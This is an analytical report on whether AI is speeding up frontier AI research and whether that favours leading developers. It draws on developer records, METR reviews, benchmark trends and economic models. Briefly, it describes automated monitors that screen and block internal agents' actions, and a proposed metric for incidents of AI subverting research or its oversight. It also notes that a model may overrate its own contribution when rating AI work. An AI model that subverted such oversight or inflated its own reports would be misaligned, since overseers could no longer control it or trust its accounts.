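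Researchers also wait for experiments. Suppose human work takes half of a project's time and computation on a fixed number of chips takes the other half. If AI makes all the human work four times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times. Researchers can work on another project while they wait, but that project needs chips too. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

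Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Counting the fixes as four years of research labour would exaggerate their value, because Anthropic had not thought them worth four years of anyone's time.

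### A trial of older and newer models

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research, which even a perfect comparison between AI and no AI would not show. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call for a randomised trial that measures the benefit of extra capability. A developer could randomly give some of its researchers its newest model and the rest an older one, then compare their progress. This would directly test whether the benefit reaches the threshold from their calibration, a gain of about 15% in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

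A trial that assigned researchers to different AI models would avoid many of the problems in METR's follow-up. Everyone would still have AI, so fewer people would refuse to take part or hold back tasks. Researchers might not know which model they had, so their expectations would have less influence. The AI developer running the trial would need to assign whole teams to one model, because colleagues share code and ideas. It would also need to give every team the same compute and decide in advance how to measure progress, such as by how much a team reduces the compute needed to train a full-sized model. The trial would probably have to last months, since the gains at He and colleagues' company grew with use.

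The size of the trial would depend mostly on which models it compared. Suppose the output of researchers with the same model typically varies by a factor of about 1.6 either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting the threshold gain between two models one point apart, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the trial would need roughly 170 researchers in each group, and more after allowing for similarities within teams. With models four points apart, the threshold gain is about 85%, and about 11 researchers in each group would be enough. But half the staff would then have to work for months with a clearly worse model, which a company racing its rivals may not accept.

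A cheaper alternative is to ask better survey questions. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and survey managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more objectively than staff judging their own work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would still be opinions, but they would help show whether faster researchers or more chips would do more to speed up the next model.

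## Developers' own records, set against the measured pace of progress

AI developers also keep records of how much of their own work AI does, and the numbers have risen very quickly. These records mostly cover the inputs to research, such as code and completed tasks. To see whether research has sped up, we have to compare them with its output, the capability of new models.

### Shares of code

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, with engineers reviewing it. Google later put the figure at 50%, then 75%. At Anthropic, Claude's share was in the low single digits until the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026 the share was over 80%.

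Each company decides what to count. Anthropic's figure covers lines merged into its production code. Its leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure probably understates Claude's share, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that ordinary software generated.

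The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much more work gets done. If engineers write as much by hand as before and AI adds the rest, a share of 75% means four times as much code. If AI only replaces code that people would have written, the same share means no extra code.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after the rate had stayed flat for four years. If Claude writes 80% of today's code, the rest is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged per day in 2024 (0.2 × 8). If Claude writes 95%, the rest is 0.4 times the 2024 amount (0.05 × 8). In both cases, most of Claude's code adds to what people used to write rather than replacing it.

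Extra code is likely to be worth less, since engineers would presumably have written the most valuable code anyway. For a similar reason, the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. Anthropic agrees that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Redwood's later post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), estimates that AI helps Anthropic about as much as making every employee work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. The post describes this as a low-confidence guess, but it is far below the fourfold gain that staff reported in Anthropic's poll.

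Anthropic has some evidence that the code also works. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to find the obscure setting responsible, work that would normally take two to three days. The success rates are less certain than they look, because another copy of Claude judges the sessions and staff may change what they ask for. Many employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though some disagree.

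### Work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a measure that covers research as well as code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) aims to track how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people and monitoring systems oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

The first of these, the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

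In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives the starting point as 1% in March.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model may overrate its own contribution. That would affect the 26% figure more than the increase from February to August, if Anthropic rated both months' work in the same way.

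Even an accurate index would leave the speed-up uncertain. Suppose the shares describe how staff would have divided their time without AI. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time and AI gave no help elsewhere, the same staff could do 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as much. If AI also halved the time staff spend on the 64% where it collaborates, the work would take 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 of the original time, and they could do 2.4 times as much. Both results are a little too high because supervision takes time.

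Much of that supervision is now automatic. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The employees who assign the agents' tasks also supervise them, but they can't follow most of what the agents do. A monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

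### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. This definition allows for a lot of human help, and more than half of successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

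OpenAI's description of its milestone resembles Anthropic's AL4, since both involve an AI system doing most of a task under supervision. But OpenAI announced that its system had reached a level of ability, while Anthropic estimated how much of its work Claude does at that level. A company could reach OpenAI's milestone and still do most of its research in other ways.

Coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute rose a hundredfold in six months, which gives some idea of how quickly the company has adopted agents. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.05%, it would now be 5%. Without the current level, we can't tell whether agents have started to compete with experiments for chips.

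### The pace of new models

The capability of new models has risen much more steadily. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year, so the latest year was at most slightly faster. The index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, but that was before developers had capable coding agents.

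Anthropic's assessment of its own pace is similar. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 finds no sustained doubling of the company's pace caused by AI. AI could still have made progress 30% or 50% faster.

Each doubling of training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, on the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold, compute adds about 10 points a year and efficiency about 7. This rough total of 17 is close to the actual rise.

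If AI had doubled the pace of algorithmic progress throughout the year, efficiency would have added 14 points instead of 7, and the index would have risen by about 24. A 20% speed-up over the same period would have added only about 1.4 extra points, which is hard to distinguish from chance differences in when companies release their models. A doubling only in the last three months would have added less than 2 extra points. The record therefore counts against a year-long doubling, unless growth in training compute slowed at the same time, but it doesn't rule out a modest speed-up or a large one that began recently.

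In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that newer models have made no clear progress on a set of real research tasks from OpenAI. If he is right, AI's share of the work may have risen partly because companies handed over more of the tasks that models could already do.

Some evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a faster pace. The company calculates its own version of the ECI from both internal and public benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online forum post, describes a stable trend in these scores until Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above it. The post's text equates the two months of progress with half a year at the normal rate, not the eight months or more in its title. One model is not enough to show whether the jump was temporary or the start of a faster trend, a question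 the post leaves open. By September, several months after Mythos Preview, Epoch's public index was still close to its earlier trend.

### Delayed and hidden effects

One reply to the sceptics is that the effects take time to appear. A model released in September depends on research from months earlier. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February, so most of the work it has led since then will benefit later models. If this explanation is right and nothing else slows down, the ECI should rise clearly faster than 15 points a year during 2027.

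The other reply, which is harder to test, is that AI may be supplying part of the extra research effort developers need as discoveries get harder to make. In that case, progress would have slowed without AI, and a steady trend would be compatible with a large contribution from it, though not with acceleration. Toner and colleagues describe a related possibility, the "expanding pie", in which further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so people would remain central even if progress were fast.

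Anthropic argues that its evidence implies compounding acceleration even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well. The company says most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If Claude does this work, each person can steer much more of it. But this would sustain acceleration only if each new model contributed enough to research to pass the threshold described earlier.

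Better data may not end this disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress could both explain away unwelcome evidence. In 2025, for example, models were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that developers would soon fix. Similarly, a growing share of automated tasks may lead to the automation of the rest, or it may only reflect that companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

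### Who checks the records

In one of its reviews of Anthropic's evidence, METR (2026) judged that the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic based that conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are bad at estimating AI's effect on their own work. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

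METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make and repeated these objections. Both the risk report and the review cover models up to Claude Opus 4.6, so they don't apply to Mythos Preview.

METR had much better access for a later assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November. It examined non-public evidence at the company. Anthropic had the right to redact such evidence, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

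METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check it. Even with access, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, which had several plausible explanations.

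### What companies could disclose

Researchers have suggested measures that would be more useful to publish than the share of code written by AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and others, proposes 14 metrics in four categories. It argues that benchmarks saturate quickly and don't show how much work AI does in practice, and that there is little data on how automation affects oversight. The table combines some of its metrics with those from two other proposals.

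| What companies could disclose | What it would help to show | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the company | Whether research is speeding up | Cunningham and colleagues; Toner and colleagues |
| How research spending divides between people, data, experiments and AI | How fast total research effort is growing | Cunningham and colleagues; Toner and colleagues |
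| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Whether AI contributes ideas as well as labour | Cunningham and colleagues |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work still needs people | *Measuring AI R&D Automation* |
| Incidents in which AI subverts the work or its oversight | Whether people can still control the research | *Measuring AI R&D Automation* |
| Gap between internal and released models | How far public measures lag behind | Toner and colleagues |

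The data in the first row would help most in settling whether research is accelerating, but none of the company figures above provides it. The data in the second would help separate a rise in productivity from a rise in spending. Anthropic's September figures partly help with this. They give the share of AI research compute that went to safety work in one week of July, which was about 6% overall and about 12% for research driven by AI, but they don't show how the company divides its resources between people, experiments and agents.

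Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and has called on other developers to do the same. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor these figures. Repeated measurements by the same method would be more informative than occasional announcements, particularly if other companies adopted the method.

Toner and colleagues give three reasons why voluntary disclosure tends to be patchy. Companies have little incentive to spend money collecting the data, some of the data is commercially sensitive, and companies may publish selectively to attract investors. Anthropic's redactions are an example of the second problem. One solution is for companies to give detailed figures to a government agency in confidence and more general ones to the public. As of January 2026, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and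 California's SB 53 imposed some transparency on frontier developers but did little to cover research automation.

A legal requirement could also backfire. Some workshop participants with government experience said frontier companies were willing to share information with agencies informally. If the law required fixed disclosures, companies' lawyers might restrict what staff could say, and the required figures could become outdated as research methods changed. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest also considering informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers at frontier companies, because most existing protections cover only illegal conduct, and a dangerous acceleration inside a company might be legal.

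## Why the loop might favour the developers already ahead, and why it might not

Faster research helps a developer pull ahead only if its rivals don't speed up by as much. A leading developer may be able to spread its costs over more customers, spend more on chips, learn from more users and do its research with a better model than anyone else has. Only the last of these advantages depends on AI helping to build AI, but the others affect how long the leader can stay ahead.

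### Costs, revenue and chips

A developer pays most of the cost of a model before it has any customers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4. Producing one more answer costs very little. A $100 million training cost adds ten cents to each answer if it is spread over a billion answers, but only one cent if it is spread over ten billion. A new rival therefore needs a great many customers to match the leader's cost per answer.

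Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected plenty of competition among less advanced models, which need fewer chips and less specialised staff.

By late 2024, monopoly looked less likely than it had a year earlier. GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals in September 2023, but by November 2024, models from 16 developers had beaten the original version, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Elon Musk's xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer with enough money could still reach the frontier.

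The rising cost of new models could still reduce the number of developers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems had grown about threefold a year, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. The market is growing too, and they could not tell whether it would grow faster than costs. Developers' revenue has also grown about threefold a year, so on these figures the two effects roughly cancel out.

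That comparison covers the whole industry. Within it, a leader whose revenue grows faster than its rivals' can buy more chips, which also help it recruit, because researchers want to work where they can run large experiments. A newcomer often has to pay extra to hire people away from the leaders.

### Learning from users

A developer can use conversations with users to find where its model fails. More users provide more of this data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Korinek and Vipra accept that this loop exists but don't consider user data the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. A developer may learn a lot from its first report of a kind of error but learns almost nothing from its millionth, so a follower can gain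 more from new reports than the leader does.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, try to find the point at which this loop would produce a monopoly. In their model, a developer's stock of useful data changes according to

change in data = η × use of the model − μ × existing data

where η is how much the developer learns from each use and μ is how fast old data lose their value. They simulated four developers, one of which started with 10% more data than the others. When η/μ was below about 1.5, the head start faded and the four ended up with equal shares of the market. Above 1.5, the head start grew until one developer had the whole market.

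The simulation shows how a small difference in learning could lead to very different markets, but 1.5 is not a reliable threshold. Zhang and Zhang set the ratio to 1.2 in their baseline without measuring it in any real company. They also derive a formula in which the market tips into monopoly if the strength of the feedback exceeds a penalty for falling behind. With their baseline values, the feedback is at least 1.58 and the penalty is 0.6, so the formula predicts monopoly where the simulation produces stable competition. It is also odd that the penalty stabilises the market in the formula, since in another of their simulations it drives the weaker developers out.

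Developers can produce synthetic data without any users, which may weaken the loop. Vipra and Korinek point out that producing it takes computing power. Replacing user data with synthetic data would therefore move the advantage from the developers with the most customers to those with the most chips.

### Using a better model before rivals can

Vipra and Korinek discussed AI improving AI only briefly in their 2023 paper. They thought that language models had advanced in occasional jumps, so a leader could keep its position only by spending heavily on research, products and marketing. They expected technological change to become rapid and sustained if models learned to "improve themselves even incrementally". Only incumbents that could afford to invest even more in all three areas at once would then have a lasting advantage.

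In their 2024 paper, Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better internal models than its competitors "will be faster at making progress on the next model version". The leader might keep pulling ahead, provided that further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. If a model could eventually improve itself without human input, they expect the leader's advantage to grow into a large monopoly.

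As evidence that the loop had started, they cited the rapid pace of AI progress and Google's report that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. Neither shows that leaders were pulling further ahead of followers. The argument also leaves out what happens when the follower builds an equally good model and starts using it for its own research.

### Two developers, four months apart

Suppose two developers have the same fixed inputs, exchange no ideas and improve their algorithms according to the same growth law, but one started four months later. Each uses its own latest model in its research. The follower then makes the same progress as the leader and always stays four months behind. The leader always has the better research assistant, but the follower has an equally good one four months later and then progresses as fast as the leader did with it.

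But the capability gap widens when progress speeds up, because it equals the progress the leader makes in four months. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the leader's algorithms are 3^(4/12) = 1.44 times as efficient as the follower's. If efficiency grows thirtyfold a year, they are 30^(4/12) = 3.1 times as efficient. Under the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues used, these gaps correspond to about 2.4 and 7.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the difference between the two models roughly triples while the leader's head start stays at four months.

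Whether the gap widens therefore depends on how the growth rate changes. If growth is slowing because ideas are getting harder to find, the gap shrinks even though the lag stays the same. The gap stays constant if growth is steady, and keeps widening if the loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Korinek and Vipra's proviso about difficulty is in effect the threshold for that acceleration, and the feedback over the past two years appears to have been below it.

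In reality, both developers' budgets grow. If the two budgets are equal on any given date, the follower can tackle each problem with more chips than the leader had when it solved the same problem four months earlier, so the lag shrinks.

### What lengthens the lag

The leader can widen its lead if it has more staff, chips or data than the follower. If these let it advance 20% faster, it makes as much progress in a year as the follower makes in 14.4 months. A 4-month lead would then grow to 6.4 months after one year, and by another 2.4 months every year after that.

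A developer with a wide capability lead could earn the money to buy those inputs. In Zhang and Zhang's model, customers choose between developers partly on capability, and at equal prices each developer's sales are proportional to its capability to the power of 2.5. If we treat the gaps in the illustration as gaps in that measure, a leader with one rival would make 71% of sales when progress is threefold a year and 94% when it is thirtyfold. The follower is four months behind in both cases, but in the second it has very little revenue to spend on chips.

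This may be the most plausible way for the research loop to favour incumbents. Faster progress widens the leader's gap over its rivals, which brings in revenue that the leader can spend on inputs that lengthen the rivals' lag. However, the power of 2.5 is an assumption, and customers may care less about capability once several models are good enough for their work. Investors can also keep a follower in business, as they did with xAI.

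A leader also has to keep doing research to stay ahead. When the leading developer in Zhang and Zhang's simulation stopped doing research, it lost nearly all its market share within three years, because customers judge a model against its current rivals.

### What shortens it

Followers can learn from published ideas. Google described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and its competitors built their own models on it. But Vipra and Korinek report that leading developers became more secretive once they could make money from their work. OpenAI withheld the size and architecture of GPT-4, and Google began to publish some of its research only after turning it into products. Staff who change employers still take some of this unpublished knowledge with them.

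Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Vipra and Korinek cite research on small models trained on ChatGPT's answers. These models could imitate ChatGPT on general questions but lacked its breadth and depth. The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning two years later did much better, so this evidence from 2023 probably understates what distillation can do. Distillation still requires access to the other model's outputs, and a developer can't overtake the leader with distillation alone.

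A follower can also rent the leader's model and use it for research, which affects the feedback loop most directly. In the example of the two developers, each month of the leader's progress might produce a model that makes research 5% faster. If the leader sells every model as soon as it is finished, the follower works with an assistant four months ahead of its own, so it advances 20% faster than the leader did at the same stage. The benefit shrinks as the follower catches up, but after a year the follower is only 2.2 months behind.

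If the leader uses each new model internally for two months before selling access to it, the follower is 3.1 months behind after a year, and the lag eventually settles at two months, the length of the delay. If the leader waits four months or more, the rented model is no better than the follower's own, so renting it does not change the lag.

A tool sold to everyone also speeds up the research of the leader's rivals. The leader's advantage therefore depends on what it keeps for internal use and for how long. In this illustration, keeping a model back stops the follower from closing the original lag but doesn't lengthen it. The leader may also be able to run more copies of the model than a rival can afford to rent, an advantage that again comes from having more chips.

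A leader that keeps a model back gives up the revenue it could have earned, and competition raises that cost. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI released seven updates in the 20 months after GPT-4 came out, several shortly after a rival took first place in a public ranking. A leader that is far ahead risks less by waiting, so the delay might be longest when the follower most needs access.

### The case for convergence

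The opposing argument starts from diminishing returns to compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer whose spending on training grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better hardware, which gives them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective. The error in predicting text is

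error = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The 1.7 is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. As both developers approach this limit, there is less and less for the richer one to gain. The table shows the results of putting these assumptions into the formula.

| Years since both spent $1,000 | Leader's budget | Follower's error | Leader's error | Gap |
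|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The gap widens for a little over three years and then narrows, even though the leader's budget keeps growing. With an older estimate of how error responds to compute, the gap peaks after about ten years.

Catching up is cheap under the same assumptions, because the cost of reaching a given level of error falls almost fourfold a year (1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92). A developer that reaches that level four months after the leader pays about 63% of what the leader paid, and one a year behind pays about a quarter. Vipra and Korinek also argue that automating machine-learning engineering encourages competition behind the frontier, because followers need fewer skilled staff.

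Users with a fixed budget catch up even faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, so a user can soon run a model close to the best one for the same money. They had little data to test any of this and called the evidence inconclusive. On one benchmark, the gap between the best model overall and the best in a fixed price range had narrowed sharply, but the gap between the best model and small models seemed constant or growing.

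Their argument also depends on the follower getting the same improvements in algorithms as the leader. The research loop could undermine that assumption, because a company may keep its AI system's discoveries to itself. If the follower's algorithms improve only 1.4-fold a year while the leader's still improve 2.8-fold, the gap after ten years is 0.29 instead of 0.09.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, argues that secrecy of this kind and algorithms that help mainly at large scale delay convergence but don't prevent it, so long as some progress is shared. This argument is about the long run, however, and the paper warns that convergence could take a long time.

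Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether their results would still apply to models trained with reinforcement learning and synthetic data, both now standard. Their formula describes how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text, and there is a limit to how well any model can do that. The newer methods could teach models skills that aren't in the text. They also cautioned that a tiny difference in average error can hide a large difference in ability, because only a small share of text requires a skill such as arithmetic.

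### Which abilities converge

The 2026 paper shows that whether the gap between a rich and a poor developer closes depends on how we measure ability. The gap always closes eventually if the measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test. Without a limit, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises by just a fixed amount each time compute is squared.

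Closely related measures can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Fogelson and colleagues use the example of a task with many steps, all of which must succeed. The table shows the results for a follower that is always twice as likely as the leader to make an error at each step.

| | Follower, early | Leader, early | Follower, later | Leader, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error at each step | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
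| Success on a ten-step task | 90.4% | 95.1% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Length of task completed half the time | 69 steps | 138 steps | 693 steps | 1,386 steps |

Someone who only needs ten-step tasks will eventually have little reason to pay for the leader's model, but someone who wants to hand over the longest possible project will find that it handles twice as many steps as its rival throughout, while the difference in steps grows tenfold. METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can handle, so it reflects the second person's needs.

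Chess is a real example of convergence. The best programs may keep improving against one another, but a cheap smartphone can already beat any human player, so a better program no longer makes a difference to someone who only wants to beat people.

For the research loop, a model should be judged by how much it adds to the search for better algorithms. If it is mainly useful for short tasks with a clear standard of success, such as fixing a bug, followers' models should soon be nearly as useful as the leader's. If most of the value comes from completing long projects reliably, the leader's model could keep its advantage indefinitely. In tests so far, agents have done well on tasks that can be scored automatically and poorly on open-ended projects, so current evidence doesn't show which kind of work will matter more once models can do both.

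Convergence also depends on whether the leader can keep paying for more compute. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if better models stop bringing in enough extra revenue, the leader's spending will slow and the compute gap may shrink. If there is no limit to the abilities customers will pay for, the revenue and the lead can both last.

### When a temporary lead could be decisive

A follower that eventually catches up may still do so too late. Fogelson and colleagues note that some rewards, such as a contract for the best model, go entirely to whoever is ahead at the time. A tiny advantage is enough to win them, even if all models are converging on the same level. Gundlach and colleagues call the period before cheap models catch up a "governance window". It would give responsible organisations time to study powerful models and design safety procedures, but it could also allow a small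 group to accumulate power.

Korinek and Vipra worry about a company building a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. The market for its product would be the entire economy, and they think control of such a system could bring an unprecedented accumulation of power, with social and political effects around the world.

The size of the lead feared in these accounts depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved ten times as fast as they do now, a rate eventually reached in Chan and colleagues' calculation, a developer four months ahead would lead by 40 months of progress at today's pace. Its algorithms would be about 39 times as efficient as the follower's, instead of 1.44 times. Their calculation assumes that AI does all the research and nothing else runs short, which is far from the present situation.

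Even with a 39-fold gap, the follower in the illustration would reach the leader's current level four months later. The lead would be decisive only if the leader used those months to get something the follower could not get afterwards, such as most of the available chips, long contracts with the largest customers, or enough political influence to keep competitors out.

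## Market data on whether capability is concentrating

If AI-assisted research favours incumbents, fewer developers should reach the frontier, leaders should keep their lead for longer, and followers should take longer and longer to catch up. A wider capability gap alone wouldn't be enough to show that incumbents are favoured, because faster progress widens the gap even when followers take the same time to catch up. Public data allow a rough test of all three predictions.

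### Who has held the record

Epoch AI tracks which model has led its Capabilities Index (ECI) over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 lead changes up to June 2026. Since then, the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that GPT-4 was an outlier at launch, but also describes the shorter leads as a sign of much fiercer competition.

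Counting models exaggerates turnover, because tenures are also short when a company replaces its own model every two months. Every record-holder since GPT-4 has come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch's scores and release dates imply that the record passed between companies only eight times, ignoring models released on the same day as a better one.

| Company with the record | Start | Days |
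|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | about 200 by the end of June 2026 |

OpenAI held the record for about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026. That fits the hypothesis better than the short tenures of individual models, which count against it. But AI-assisted research probably didn't start OpenAI's long spells, because they began in September 2024 with its first reasoning models, before developers had capable coding agents.

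OpenAI's latest period in the lead also rests on very small differences. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch had put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds models and tests, and its later figures put GPT-5.5 Pro back in front by 0.3 points. The uncertainty interval for GPT-5.5 Pro alone is about 12 points wide.

The same two companies still led later in the year. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that their successors then took the top two places.

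Who leads also depends on the test. Lee found that Fable 5.1 beat Astra on software engineering by 167 to 164, and software engineering probably matters more to the research loop than the overall score does. On a separate index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, the top five models in late October 2026 were all from Anthropic or OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place by one point. Within weeks Claude Fable 5.2 had passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

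In a third ranking, Arena, people choose between anonymous answers. For the week of 16 to 22 November, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists three Google models at the top, then one from Meta and six from Anthropic. OpenAI had none in the top ten. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd, but its rating was only 39 points below the leader's. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the leader's answer to Kimi K3's about 56% of the time.

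### The distance to other developers

A record shows only who came first, so the next table uses Epoch's scores to compare other developers with the leader in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150.0, and in June 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3.

| Developer | Model by August 2025 | Points behind | Model by June 2026 | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.7 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.3 |
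| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 2.9 | Grok 4.3 Beta | 12.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 5.1 | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek | R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.0 | V4-Pro | 11.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 9.6 | Kimi K2.6 | 9.9 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0 | Muse Spark | 6.7 |

The average gap barely changed, from 7.4 points to 7.9, but some companies' gaps changed a lot. xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek fell at least three points further behind the leader, while Anthropic and Meta got closer. In August 2025, four of these companies were within six points of the leader. By June 2026 only Anthropic was, though Google and Meta were just outside that range. This is some evidence for the first prediction, since OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled away from most of the others.

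Both leads and setbacks have been temporary so far. Meta had the weakest model in the table in 2025, but by September 2026 it ranked third among developers on Artificial Analysis's index. Google took the lead on that index in November, after what Tom's Hardware called irregular releases for much of the year. xAI was close to the front in mid-2025 and far behind by spring 2026, but in November its Grok 4.7 and models from Meta and Moonshot beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on knowledge work.

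New companies still enter the market, but mostly below the frontier. In November, Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, and Baidu released lower-cost models. This fits Vipra and Korinek's expectation that competition would be strongest among less advanced models. No company founded since GPT-4's release has held the ECI record, although xAI came close with Grok 4.

### The lag of open-weight models

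Followers that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the easiest to study. Epoch AI found that the best of these models were on average three months and about 7 ECI points behind the frontier up to October 2025, and four months and 8 points behind since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening.

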